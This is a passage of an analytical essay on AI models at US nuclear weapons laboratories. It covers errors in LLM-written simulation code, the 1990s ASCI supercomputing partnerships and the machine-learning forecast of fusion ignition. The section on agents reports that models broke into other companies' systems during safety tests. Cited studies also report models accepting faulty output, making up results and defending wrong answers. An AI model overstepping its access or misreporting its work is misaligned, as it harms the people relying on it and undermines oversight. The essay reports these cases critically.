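Supporters of the partnerships can point out that the laboratories also help detect and prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Several Genesis challenges concern this work. One uses AI to search satellite images and other data for signs that someone is moving dangerous radioactive material, and another would speed up nuclear forensics, in which analysts trace recovered material to its source. Alvira argues that AI could support International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. She sees this as a technical subject where treaty members might cooperate despite their other disputes.

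AI could also help with the test ban, for example by distinguishing the signals of small explosions from those of earthquakes. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* calls the available data on one seismic event, about which the United States had made assertions, inconclusive. It recommends that nuclear-armed states agree on voluntary measures to show that activity at their old test sites is legitimate. If governments agreed to such measures, better analysis would make them more convincing.

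This reply justifies some of the AI work at the laboratories, but not the work on new warheads, which NNSA can fund and staff separately. Most of the requested money is also for weapons. NNSA asked for $32.8 billion for fiscal year 2027, including $27.4 billion for weapons activities, and Tri-Valley CAREs puts the weapons share of Livermore's requested budget at about 89 percent. Inspectors of civilian nuclear material could use better AI tools now, because those inspections already take place. Tools for counting American and Russian strategic warheads could not be used to verify a treaty until the two governments negotiate a replacement for New START.

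## The safety objection to models inside weapons laboratories

The safety objection to designing warheads with commercial AI models is that general-purpose models are too unreliable and too poorly understood for work in which an unnoticed mistake could have grave results. A hidden flaw could make a warhead fail or make it more dangerous in an accident, and the laboratories might not discover it for decades because the United States no longer explodes warheads to test them. Even someone who wants the United States to build new warheads can hold this objection.

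### Who makes the objection

Heidy Khlaaf, who dismissed Anthropic's nuclear classifier as security theater, is among the most persistent critics. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) points out that Cold War analysts worked out how much risk society would accept from nuclear systems, while governments have yet to agree on a comparable limit for AI. In Weihe's interview, *AI algorithms are unsuitable for safety-critical applications*, Khlaaf says policymakers disregard the risks because they do not understand how unreliable the systems are. Her institute, AI Now, also opposes the use of generative AI in licensing civil and defense nuclear facilities, where "even minute errors" can breach safety limits (*Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*).

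The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington research group, likewise holds that general-purpose models cannot meet the standard for safety-critical work, mainly because they are unreliable, people cannot interpret them, and operators cannot intervene in their internal workings while they run. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* also calls for new safety reviews in every country with nuclear weapons.

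Much of this criticism concerns machines that operate reactors or weapons. New Lines defines safety-critical systems as those whose failure during operation would cause harm. A model that helps a physicist write code does not run inside a warhead, and the physicist can discard its answer. For laboratory work, then, the objection depends on whether a bad answer would affect a decision before anyone caught it.

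### Confident errors that experts accept

A language model writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *Don't get ghosted*, from the research library at Los Alamos National Laboratory, tells staff to verify references because ChatGPT sometimes invents them. Readers can easily catch an invented reference by looking it up.

Errors in physics can be much harder to see. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a study of simulations built with the help of a language model, calls a simulation a "false summit" if it looks correct to anyone below a certain level of expertise. Asking the model to check its work can make matters worse. In some cases the study describes, the model gave sophisticated, consistent arguments for a wrong result, and further questions only strengthened the false justification.

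In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report prepared with AI wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and US forces nearly boarded it, according to the Pentagon's account in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, said an analyst appeared to have used a chatbot. The headline of Biddle (2026), *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further than the known facts, since US forces did not board the ship and nobody knows whether doing so would have led to war. Still, trained staff passed a false claim up the chain of command, which is the failure that critics fear in a laboratory.

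Weapons scientists quickly adopted their model. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, said he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it" (Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*). Heavy use gives reviewers more answers to check, though it does not show that anyone has accepted a wrong one.

### Faults in generated simulation code

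Grider also told Vox that he hoped the laboratory could "get out of the code business". The published evidence of hidden errors is strongest for code, because a program can run without error messages and still solve the wrong problem.

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 220 engineering problems to set up in MOOSE, a simulation platform developed at Idaho National Laboratory. It compared the equations in each generated file with those the problem required. When three leading models could use only error messages to repair their files, 74 to 83 percent of the files ran, but 39 to 40 percent of all cases ran with the wrong physics, about half of those that ran. When the models received a list of the differences between the intended and actual equations, that share fell to between 28 and 31 percent of all cases, still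 about a third of the files that ran. A file could count as running if it showed no error in the first two seconds, so some of the faulty files might have crashed later.

Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, ran a test closer to weapons work. They asked eight models to write scripts for three tasks in LAMMPS, a program from Sandia that simulates the motion of atoms. In the hardest task, a projectile hits a niobium target hard enough to break it apart from within. Only one of the 80 scripts for that task was fully correct. The models ranged from GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, and included o3, the model Los Alamos named as running on Venado. When the researchers gave two models a tool that checks scripts automatically, five of six scripts were correct. Six scripts are too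 few to establish a success rate, but the improvement suggests that much of the problem is fixable.

The size of a mistake doesn't reliably predict whether anyone will notice it. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives the example of a simulation that should advance in steps of two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). Steps of one femtosecond do little harm, but steps of three can corrupt the results without crashing the program, and only someone who reads the script will find out. Models that run such programs don't reliably investigate either. *PRBench* (2026), which had models reproduce published physics papers, found that they typically accepted faulty output as valid and at worst made up results.

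Better models may not remove this problem. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026) found that weaker models mostly write programs that fail to run, while the main difficulty for stronger ones is getting the science right. A newer model could therefore make fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of them could be hidden.

These studies used public software. Weapons codes are secret, so a commercial model was probably trained on little similar code and may do worse at first. But the people who use those codes know them unusually well.

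### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running programs or changing files. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and then Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during safety tests (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). These companies know their own models better than any customer does, yet they failed to contain them. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf criticizes AI companies for often ignoring safety and security practices that other industries established long ago.

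Scientists appear to use OpenAI's model on Venado mainly as a chatbot, which has less opportunity than an agent to do damage on its own. That could change, because the Genesis Mission already offers research teams software for agents. Scientific American reports that one of the mission's published challenges is to build an automated system that would schedule weapons experiments, steer them in real time and run diagnostics. If such a system changed a setting without permission, it could spoil measurements that scientists need to check their simulations. No weapons laboratory has publicly reported such an incident.

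### Refusal settings changed for government use

Companies train public models to refuse some requests, including many about weapons. A laboratory can't do much weapons work with a model that will not discuss explosives. In his War on the Rocks essay, Brandon Williams wrote that the laboratories' license for the model behind the Aires Tide test vehicle came with guardrails "specially configured" for national security. He did not describe the changes.

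A company can switch off a separate filter without changing the model itself, or it can train the model further to refuse less, which may also change other behavior unintentionally. Either way, safety tests of the public version do not fully apply to the laboratory's version, so someone has to test that version separately.

In February 2026, Jeans and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to supply models for classified networks without many of their standard restrictions. OpenAI's agreement for an unclassified military network lifted many of the usual usage rules but kept some safeguards (The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*). By May, seven companies had signed agreements for classified use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.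 The restrictions are mostly rules about what a customer may do, and relaxing them does not necessarily change how a model answers.

Of the four routes, this is the weakest argument against laboratory use, because the people asking the questions have clearances and a legitimate need for the answers. Loosened refusals would matter more if an employee with bad intentions used the model, or if the laboratory connected it to equipment.

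### What isolation changes

An air gap is a strong defense against some of these dangers. An agent on a classified network cannot break into a company across the internet, and the model's weights are harder to steal. But Venado's network connects three laboratories, so an agent with broad permissions could still damage files or other scientists' work inside it. The air gap also doesn't prevent the model from giving a scientist a wrong answer.

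Isolation removes some protections too. Anthropic could see how people used its service, which is how it found out that a group in Yemen was writing rocket software with Claude. OpenAI cannot see how people use Venado, so the laboratories would have to look for misuse and recurring errors themselves. Independent researchers, who often find flaws in public models, cannot test the laboratories' version. Government testers with the right clearances could, but people have questioned their independence. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

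An isolated model also becomes outdated. In the LAMMPS study, the share of scripts with valid syntax rose from 74 to 91 percent in about a year, and a laboratory that keeps its old model misses such gains. But keeping the same model has a safety advantage, because scientists can learn its particular weaknesses and repeat earlier tests under the same conditions.

### Whether human review is enough

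Defenders reply that people remain responsible. According to Williams, the engineers who chose the final Aires Tide design also confirmed that it met the original requirements. He wrote that AI can support but "never replace" human expertise and accountability.

Simulation, which the laboratories also used on Aires Tide, is a good check on a design produced by a model if the simulation code is independent of the model. The codes that the laboratories have checked against decades of experiments meet that condition. But if scientists let a language model rewrite those codes, the same kind of error could appear in both the design and the code meant to catch it.

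Williams also argues that AI gets around a shortage of engineering talent. But the same shortage makes his promise of human review harder to keep, because a good reviewer needs to know almost as much as a good designer. Earl Lawrence, a chief scientist in Los Alamos's AI office, told Vox that the laboratory had to be "intentional" about training young scientists. They used to learn by doing the routine work that AI can now do. A laboratory that neglects their training will eventually run short of people who can recognize an answer that only looks right.

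The published studies give qualified support to review. In Holbrook and colleagues' procedure, a specialist checked the scripts against a list of required values and their allowed tolerances. This let experts in the physics find errors without knowing the programming language well. But they had to write the list first, and the researchers revised it repeatedly to cover all the ways a script could fail. A reviewer who judges only whether a script looks reasonable has a harder job.

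None of this research measured how often a busy weapons scientist approves a wrong script, and the laboratories don't appear to have published such a measurement. They could make one easily by planting known errors in generated code and counting how many their staff find.

Williams also replies that designing a weapon is separate from deciding to use it, which only the President may do. Herbert Lin of Stanford agrees that nobody in government is proposing to let AI launch nuclear weapons. This answers critics such as Marcus (2026), whose *Code Red for Humanity?* cites an experiment in which models commanding countries in simulated crises usually resorted to nuclear weapons. A model's behavior in a war game is weak evidence of whether it can help design a test vehicle.

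Separating weapons design from launch decisions does not address the worry about hidden flaws, because a flaw would be in the warhead regardless of who ordered its use. Design work also informs the President's decisions. A mistake in the analysis behind the laboratory directors' annual reports could mislead the President even if the President never used a chatbot.

### One wrong number

Suppose an engineer wants to know how long a foam layer would protect a warhead component in a fire. An AI model writes the simulation with the right equations but assumes a typical thermal conductivity for foam, 0.04 watts per meter per kelvin, when the foam in the weapon has a conductivity of 0.05.

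The time heat takes to cross the layer is roughly proportional to *L*²*ρc*/*k*, where *L* is the thickness, *ρ* the density, *c* the heat capacity and *k* the conductivity. Because *k* is 20 percent too low, the predicted time is 25 percent too long. If the foam protects the component for 40 minutes, the simulation gives 50.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Running the program | Missed. The program runs normally. |
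| Solving a test problem with a known answer | Missed. The test problem comes with its own constants. |
| Comparing the code with a written specification | Caught if the specification gives 0.05 and the code states its own value openly. |
| Repeating the calculation with another program | Caught if the second team looks up the conductivity for itself. |
| Expert review | Caught if the reviewer compares the number with measurements. Missed if the reviewer only asks whether it is plausible. |
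| Heating the real part in a fire test | Caught, unless the engineer adjusts some other uncertain value until the simulation fits. |

Automated comparison could miss this error. Song and colleagues' checker flags constants that are off by more than 10 percent, so it could catch this one. But it does not check values inside complicated material definitions, and it counts a wrong constant as less serious than a wrong equation, so the file could still pass overall. If the engineer never specified the conductivity, a specification written by the same model might contain the same 0.04.

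Fusion researchers use several of these checks together. Pacific Fusion, which designs fusion targets, tested its simulation code, FLASH, against problems with known solutions and against experiments (*Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (2025)). *Validation of FLASH for magnetically driven inertial confinement fusion target design* (2025) also compared FLASH with HYDRA, an established code. A one-dimensional FLASH run closely matched a two-dimensional HYDRA run, but the researchers cautioned that this did not prove their result correct, because a one-dimensional run should normally predict better performance than a two-dimensional one.

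How much several checks help depends on how independent they are. If three checks each miss one error in ten and fail for unrelated reasons, about one error in a thousand gets past all three. If all three take the conductivity from the same faulty file, they can all miss the error.

That leaves the fire test as the best safeguard, and the laboratories could afford more physical tests if AI makes test hardware as cheap as Williams says. The laboratories can heat a foam layer or fly a test vehicle, but they can't set off a complete warhead. For the nuclear explosive, they rely on partial experiments, such as x-ray movies of imploding mock materials, and on data from nuclear explosive tests, which ended in 1992.

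The laboratory could also prevent this fault before any of the checks by requiring generated code to read every constant from a database of measured values that laboratory staff maintain. The model could still select the wrong foam from the database, but a reviewer would see the name of the material, which is much easier to recognize as wrong than 0.04.

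## Whether the supercomputing partnerships of the 1990s are a sound precedent

The simulation codes that could catch a language model's mistakes owe much to an earlier partnership with industry, the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI). In the mid-1990s, the Department of Energy began paying computer companies to develop machines fast enough for simulations to replace nuclear tests. Defenders of the AI agreements can fairly cite ASCI as evidence that the weapons laboratories know how to work with commercial suppliers, but the department had much more control over the computer makers than it has over AI companies.

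### Replacing tests with calculation

The weapons codes of the early 1990s left out much of the physics and usually modeled a warhead in one or two dimensions. They also contained numbers that designers had adjusted to match explosive tests. Those adjustments become less trustworthy as warheads age. Larzelere (2009), in *Delivering Insight*, a history that Livermore commissioned from one of ASCI's early leaders, gives the laboratory's 1994 estimate of what a better simulation would need:

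- A two-dimensional simulation of one crucial stage of the explosion took 500 hours on a Cray YMP, a leading supercomputer of the time.
- Three dimensions would take about 1,000 times as long, and better physics another 100 times, for a total of 50 million hours.
- To finish in 100 hours, designers would need the equivalent of 500,000 Crays. At 333 million operations per second each, that is about 167 trillion operations per second.

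ASCI's planners expected more efficient programs to somewhat reduce the computing power needed, and set the goal at 100 trillion calculations per second. Livermore's best computer could do 13.7 billion, so the goal required a gain of more than 7,000-fold. Under Moore's Law, the industry's rule of thumb that chip performance doubles about every 18 months, the gain in ten years would be only about 100-fold. The planners could not wait longer than that, because they needed scientists with test experience to compare the simulations with old test data, and most of those scientists would soon retire.

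Congress gave ASCI $85 million for fiscal year 1996, nearly twice what the President had requested. The program's budget reached $747 million in 2001, and its first decade cost more than $5.2 billion. Only about 15 percent of that paid for the computers themselves.

| Machine | Laboratory and maker | In service | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia, Intel | 1997 | 1.3 trillion on a standard benchmark |
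| Blue Pacific | Livermore, IBM | 1999 | 3 trillion at peak, 2.1 trillion on the benchmark |
| Blue Mountain | Los Alamos, Silicon Graphics | 1999 | 3 trillion at peak, 1.6 trillion on the benchmark |
| ASCI White | Livermore, IBM | 2000 | 12 trillion |
| Purple | Livermore, IBM | 2005 | 100 trillion |

ASCI Red was the first computer to exceed a trillion operations per second. Many computer scientists had doubted that anyone could do this before 2000, or that thousands of processors could work usefully on one problem. Sandia used the machine until 2005, though one trade columnist had imagined it abandoned in a museum.

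### How the bargain worked

The department wanted computers that no company sold, and the industry that might build them was shrinking quickly. Of the nine manufacturers that took part in an ASCI workshop in September 1994, four had gone bankrupt or left the supercomputer business within a year. Those four had designed their products for the government, which was buying less.

ASCI therefore paid for development but asked companies to use technology they could also sell to others. ASCI Red contained 9,216 Pentium Pro processors, which Intel also sold for desktop computers. For each of the two Blue machines, the department first received a smaller system so that programmers could start work while the manufacturer developed the full one.

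The contracts allowed for failure. IBM and Livermore agreed to renegotiate the work and the price if IBM could not deliver what it promised. Without that clause, a company would have been rash to commit to a machine that depended on parts nobody had invented yet.

A separate program called PathForward paid companies to develop specific missing technologies, such as networks that connect thousands of processors. It also supported Lustre, a system for storing files across many disks. Livermore later used both kinds of technology in cheaper clusters for research unrelated to weapons. IBM also helped develop a very high-resolution display for viewing simulation results and later sold it commercially.

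The laboratories wrote the weapons software themselves and kept it secret, so Intel could build a computer for Sandia without learning how a warhead worked. Sandia did not need to own Intel's chip designs to run its codes. The arrangement did not always give the manufacturer a lasting business. Intel stopped selling complete supercomputers within about a year of delivering ASCI Red because it was competing with its own chip customers.

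### What ran late and over budget

The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) was much less impressed than Larzelere. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (1999) found that the department's cost estimate for fiscal years 1996 to 2001 had risen from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion in four years. Some of the increase came from relying more on simulation, and some from poor estimating. The department could not tell which projects were over budget because it did not track costs by project.

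The auditors also had trouble finding out what was late. The program had hundreds of milestones, and most had no definition of success. Los Alamos officials had not heard of one milestone that the program called critical, and thought it was Sandia's. Sandia officials said they had met it, but could not say exactly what it had required. Half of Sandia's software projects were behind schedule or delayed by changes in funding or plans. One important project was six months late, although its paperwork showed nearly every milestone met.

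The hardware work went better. Manufacturers delivered most machines on time, though Blue Mountain was unstable and did not pass all its acceptance tests on schedule. The department announced a world speed record without mentioning that the test was much easier than the one in the contract. GAO said the speed would have been half as high on the contract's test.

The department agreed to define its milestones better and report progress every quarter. It refused to track costs by project or to put ASCI under its highest level of oversight, saying its existing systems were enough. A year earlier, GAO had also criticized the department for buying supercomputers while existing ones were partly idle. Ernest Moniz, then an under secretary, replied that counting idle processors ignored the technical limits of the world's fastest machines, as Nextgov's *GAO* (1998) reported. His answer was reasonable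 for new machines that programmers were still learning to use, but it doesn't excuse the missing milestone definitions and cost records.

The program reached its goal of 100 trillion operations per second in October 2005. Larzelere counts this as success within ten years, though GAO had recorded a target of fiscal year 2004. According to Larzelere, the program also met a software goal, which was to simulate the explosion of a complete weapon with three-dimensional features by the end of 2001 and compare the result with a nuclear test.

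### Objections to simulation and to the university centers

Some critics in the 1990s thought simulation would never replace testing. In a 1996 report, Representative Floyd Spence, who chaired the House National Security Committee, quoted Sandia's director as saying that scientists still did not understand some aspects of nuclear explosions "at the level of physical principles", and questioned whether anyone could simulate those aspects. Faster computers did not fully resolve this doubt, because solving equations more precisely does not correct errors in the equations themselves.

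Arms control advocates had the opposite worry, that simulation would work and the knowledge would spread, and their concern extended to universities. In July 1997 the department chose five centers, at Stanford, Caltech, Chicago, Utah and Illinois, and promised each about $4 million to $5 million a year. The centers would simulate jet engines, shock waves in explosives, exploding stars, accidental fires and rockets. The American Institute of Physics (AIP 1997) reported that the ten-year program would cost $250 million and give the universities about 10 percent of the time on the department's new machines.

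Christopher Paine and Matthew McKinzie of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group with a nuclear program, considered the university alliances in *Does the U.S. Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship Program Pose a Proliferation Threat?*, a shorter version of which appeared in 1998. The objection to such centers is that unclassified research can still teach skills that a weapons designer needs. Exploding stars and hydrogen bombs, for example, both involve thermonuclear burning, and universities publish their methods and train students from many countries.

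The department defended the centers by pointing out that the applications were unclassified. It also wanted outside scientists to check its approach to simulation, which they could not do with secret codes. But officials acknowledged that the centers were connected to the weapons program. Gil Weigand, ASCI's first director, listed training "the next generation of stockpile stewards" among the centers' purposes. When the department renewed the centers, NNSA (2003) quoted its acting head, Linton Brooks, calling university collaborations a key means of recruiting.

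These answers dealt with secrecy better than with proliferation. The department could keep warhead dimensions out of a university but could not stop students from taking their general skills elsewhere. It is unknown whether any did so to another country's benefit, and the same skills are useful for designing engines and studying stars. The program continues under another name. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, it now has centers at nine universities and covers aspects of weapons assessment, design, code development and manufacturing.

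Critics were also right that ASCI had aims beyond maintaining old warheads. Paul Messina, who ran the program after Weigand, described its goal as simulating "new weapons designs" as well as the effects of aging (Messina, in *The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative*).

### Five comparisons with the AI agreements

In the 1990s the department decided how fast a computer it needed and paid the industry to build it sooner. Science & Technology Review (1998), Livermore's magazine, wrote that American computer companies "must dramatically speed up" their work to meet ASCI's goal. Brandon Williams now describes the reverse, saying that government no longer sets the pace or can "set the terms", according to FedScoop.

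Money explains much of the change. ASCI spent roughly $800 million on computers over ten years, if the estimate of 15 percent of $5.2 billion is right. Nvidia has pledged more to the Genesis Mission, $1 billion, at least on paper and without adjusting for inflation. A buyer can insist on a specification more easily when it pays for development than when the supplier offers the product cheaply or for nothing. Still, ASCI never controlled the whole industry, since its machines depended on chips that companies had developed for the mass market.

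Contract terms and the pace of technical progress are also separate matters, although Williams treats them as one. The government could not make Intel's chips improve faster, but it could write a contract requiring a certain speed on a certain calculation. For the Blue machines, the laboratories required a trillion operations per second on a code that resembled their own work more closely than the usual benchmark did. They could likewise require a language model to pass a test on their own problems before accepting it. OpenAI and Los Alamos have not published any such requirement for the model on Venado.

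In the 1990s, the laboratories owned the supercomputers they bought, though the manufacturers kept the designs. An AI company licenses a copy of its model and remains the owner. It may also want a say in how customers use the model, as Anthropic did, whereas computer makers did not usually tell a laboratory what it could calculate. Critics who want limits on weapons work may prefer the AI companies' approach, but it gives a private supplier influence that IBM did not have.

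The supercomputing partnerships of the 1990s give little guidance on relying on a machine's judgment, because the laboratories were buying speed and supplying the judgment themselves. A supercomputer carries out instructions that laboratory staff have written. It can be slow, break down or, rarely, do arithmetic wrong. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium chip made errors in some divisions, and anyone could confirm it, because each division has one right answer. A language model, by contrast, suggests which shape to try, which equation to use or how to write the program. Often several answers are acceptable, and only an expert can tell which ones are not.

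The contrast has limits, because ASCI's codes contained many human judgments about which physics to include, and scientists could trust their results too much. But the people who had made those judgments worked at the laboratories and could explain them.

In 1997 ASCI's managers added a program for verification (checking that a code solves its equations correctly) and validation (checking that they are the right equations). Staff could read the code line by line and compare its results with nuclear tests. They can't read a language model's weights that way, so they have to judge the model by its answers.

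Even ASCI spent little on verification and validation at first. For fiscal year 1999, the department requested $13 million for it, about 2.5 percent of ASCI's $516 million. GAO found that the department had formally reviewed only one software milestone by mid-1999. ASCI's record does not show that the laboratories check new tools thoroughly when they are in a hurry.

AI systems are in some respects easier to replace than the supercomputers of the 1990s. Moving weapons codes to machines with thousands of processors meant rewriting them, and Messina said in early 1999 that ASCI was spending $100 million a year to adapt existing programs (Route Fifty's *Supercomputing's next frontier strains software* (1999)). A scientist can put the same question to a different chatbot without rewriting anything. But a laboratory that builds its procedures around one company's agents could find them as hard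 to replace as a supercomputer.

ASCI's managers took the risk of depending on one supplier seriously. They had money for one Blue machine but found enough to buy two, with different designs from different companies. The Silicon Graphics design was more ambitious and had to be scaled back. Livermore had wanted it too, but took the IBM machine because it seemed safer. When Sandia retired ASCI Red, it chose a Cray successor that could run the old programs with little change. By contrast, Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, has only one publicly known supplier of a frontier model.

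### What each side can claim

Supporters can fairly cite ASCI against the claim that a company with other customers has no place in the weapons program. Commercial technology let the laboratories obtain computers they could not have built alone, and the companies supplied them without needing warhead secrets. Skeptics were wrong to expect that ASCI Red would be useless, which is a reason not to dismiss AI over its clumsy first versions.

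The precedent gives much weaker support for adopting AI quickly on the companies' terms. ASCI had a deadline, but the government chose the goal, wrote the acceptance tests and paid more than one manufacturer. The publicly known AI agreements have few of these features. They also bring in systems that give advice, which ASCI's suppliers never provided.

The 1999 GAO audit may be the most useful part of the record for critics. The department had published a cost estimate, so GAO could show that costs had risen by 70 percent. Nobody outside the government can make that comparison for the OpenAI agreement at Los Alamos, which has no public price, schedule or performance target.

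## Whether AI maintains existing warheads or helps design new ones

ASCI's managers wanted simulations for both assessing aging warheads and trying out new ones, and AI has revived that dual purpose. The weapons laboratories use machine learning for much the same tasks on a 40-year-old warhead as on a new design, so it is rarely possible to tell from the software which kind of work is being done. The military requirement behind a project and how much the warhead differs from any the United States has detonated are better clues.

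### Where the law draws the line

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2003, Congress defined a nuclear weapon as new if its pit or its second stage (the part that supplies most of the energy in a thermonuclear weapon) was neither in the stockpile nor in production in December 2002. A weapon is modified if the department changes an existing pit or second stage to meet a military requirement that the weapon did not originally have. Work that keeps an old weapon able to meet its original requirements counts as life extension. The department has to specifically ask Congress for money to take a new or modified weapon past an early stage of development.

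Whether work counts as life extension under these definitions does not depend on the tools engineers use. A laboratory could use a language model every day to refurbish an old bomb and stay within life extension, and it could fall outside it by designing a new pit without any AI.

Maintaining warheads and designing new ones overlap in practice. Some of the factories that made the original materials have closed, so even a faithful refurbishment may need substitutes, and scientists have to predict how the warhead will behave with them. Officials also described the B61-12 bomb as a life extension, although it gained a guided tail that makes it more accurate.

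### What machine learning does with a warhead

Surrogate models are the most important use. Scientists build one in four steps:

1. They choose what to vary, such as the thickness of a layer or the strength of a material, and run the full simulation for many combinations.
2. They fit a neural network, or a simpler statistical model, to the results.
3. They query the network about combinations that nobody has simulated. A good surrogate also gives an estimate of its own error, which usually grows with distance from the original runs.
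4. They run the full simulation again where that error is large and refit the network.

Surrogates can greatly reduce computing time. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing*, Menon, Jekel and colleagues (2026) used a neural network as a surrogate for an unclassified problem in which a copper plate hits a copper target at two kilometers per second. A full simulation took about 30 minutes and the surrogate about 10 milliseconds. At those speeds, a million runs one after another would take 57 years with full simulations and less than three hours with the surrogate. But the researchers first had to train it on 1,024 full simulations, and it may be inaccurate outside the range they covered. They recommend using the surrogate to find promising regions and then checking the best candidates with full simulations.

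Questions about an aging warhead usually fall within such a range because they concern small changes, like a widened gap or hardened foam.

Estimating how plutonium ages is closer to pure maintenance. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so only about one atom in 700 decays in 50 years. But each decay knocks thousands of neighboring atoms out of place, most of which settle back, and leaves behind helium that collects in tiny bubbles. The laboratories have sped up their research on this damage by adding plutonium-238, which decays much faster, to test samples. Machine learning can turn scattered measurements of density or strength into a curve with an error band. It can also approximate slow quantum calculations of the forces between atoms, letting scientists simulate larger pieces of metal. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, concluded that most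 types of pit would last at least a century. A designer of new pits needs the same basic data on plutonium, but has less use for predictions of how it changes over decades.

Inspection is harder to assign to either purpose, because a factory needs to check every warhead it makes, whether the design is old or new. Technicians take apart a few warheads of each type every year to look for cracks, corrosion and other changes, and a neural network can mark suspicious spots on x-ray images for a person to examine. Real defects are rare, so engineers often train the network on sound parts to flag anything that looks different. The same method can find pores in a 3D-printed part while it is being printed.

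Designers can also start with the performance they want and search for a shape or material that provides it. Livermore's ICECap project does this for fusion capsules, tiny spheres of fuel that lasers compress. According to *Inertial Confinement Fusion on El Capitan*, the project uses Bayesian optimization, a method that chooses each new simulation by considering both how promising a region of designs looks and how little is known about it. The project looks for capsules that reliably give a high yield despite small faults in the capsule or the laser.

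A search can serve maintenance if the goal is to match an old part, for instance by finding a new foam that behaves like a discontinued one. If the goal is a smaller or more powerful warhead, the search is design work. Searching for a new design is also riskier than checking an existing one. If a surrogate overrates some shapes by 5 percent and underrates others by 5 percent, a search for the best shape will tend to pick the overrated ones. Full simulations of the chosen shapes can correct the surrogate's errors but not errors in the simulation itself, which will bias the search in the same way.

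### The forecast of fusion ignition

The best-documented success of machine learning at a weapons laboratory is a forecast of a fusion experiment at Livermore's National Ignition Facility. A few days before the experiment, a team at the laboratory told its leaders that the odds of ignition were about even. On December 5, 2022, the facility fired 192 lasers at a target containing a capsule of heavy hydrogen. The fusion reactions released 3.15 megajoules, compared with 2.05 megajoules of laser energy, and so met the usual definition of ignition for the first time.

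Livermore scientists built the model from the laboratory's HYDRA simulation code, neural networks trained on the code's results, and measurements from past shots. It was not a commercial model or a chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 of that year, five days before the shot.

The team's main problem was that shots of the same design gave very different results, because no two capsules or laser pulses are quite alike. A shot in August 2021 had released a record 1.35 megajoules, and Livermore then repeated that design several times. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team used the repeats. They ran about 30,000 simulations of the capsule, varying eight inputs, including the timing of the shocks, how lopsided the implosion was and how much unwanted material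 mixed into the fuel, and trained a surrogate on the results.

For each shot, the team then looked for the inputs that best explained the measurements. That took about a million evaluations, far too many to run on the full simulation. Together, the results showed how much each fault varied from shot to shot.

The December design had a thicker capsule and more laser energy, so the old surrogate network did not fit it. The team could have as little as two weeks to make a prediction, which was not enough time to run another 30,000 simulations. It therefore ran dozens of simulations of the new design at carefully chosen points and used them to adapt the old network, a technique called transfer learning. It then fed the faults it had inferred from earlier shots through the adapted network and calculated the probability of ignition as the share of outcomes in which the fusion energy exceeded the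 laser energy.

Published accounts give different figures for that probability. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives 50.2 percent and says the model's projected yield was two to three times the 2021 record. The actual yield was 2.3 times the record. Kustowski and colleagues give 48 percent. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) gives a figure above 70 percent and describes the prediction as made before the experiment.

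| Account | December 2022 shot | August 2021 design |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 50.2% | 17.3% |
| Kustowski and colleagues, November 2023 | 48% | 7% |
| Spears and colleagues, August 2025 | More than 70% | Not in the abstract |

An interview with Kelli Humbird, one of the team's physicists, probably explains the difference. According to Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, later changes to the physics in the model raised the figure from 50 to 70 percent, and the final number was 74 percent. By then the team knew how the shot had turned out, so only the figure near 50 percent was a real forecast. An Imperial College London summary of a talk about the work also gives a probability of around 50 percent a week before the shot.

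One successful shot can't show which number was better. A 74 percent chance of ignition makes success only about 1.5 times as likely as a 50 percent chance does. Humbird herself said that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model." Stronger evidence comes from later shots at the higher laser energy, which Kustowski and colleagues report also agreed with the predictions, although the modelers made that comparison themselves.

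Annie Kritcher's team had already chosen the thicker capsule, with the help of conventional HYDRA simulations, before the machine-learning team forecast how well it would withstand the faults seen in earlier shots. But the same method can help to choose designs. Kustowski and colleagues used it to compare three capsules that nobody had yet fired, and estimated their chances of ignition at 83, 93 and 74 percent.

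Livermore lists stockpile stewardship among the method's applications. Moving from capsules to warheads is a large step, however, because the capsule forecast depended on repeated shots of one design, and a new shot soon showed whether it was right. The laboratories can't explode a warhead several times to learn how its performance varies. They have some test results for old types, but for a new type they would have to assume that it fails in the same ways as its predecessors, and they could not check that assumption with a full explosion.

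### Margin divided by uncertainty

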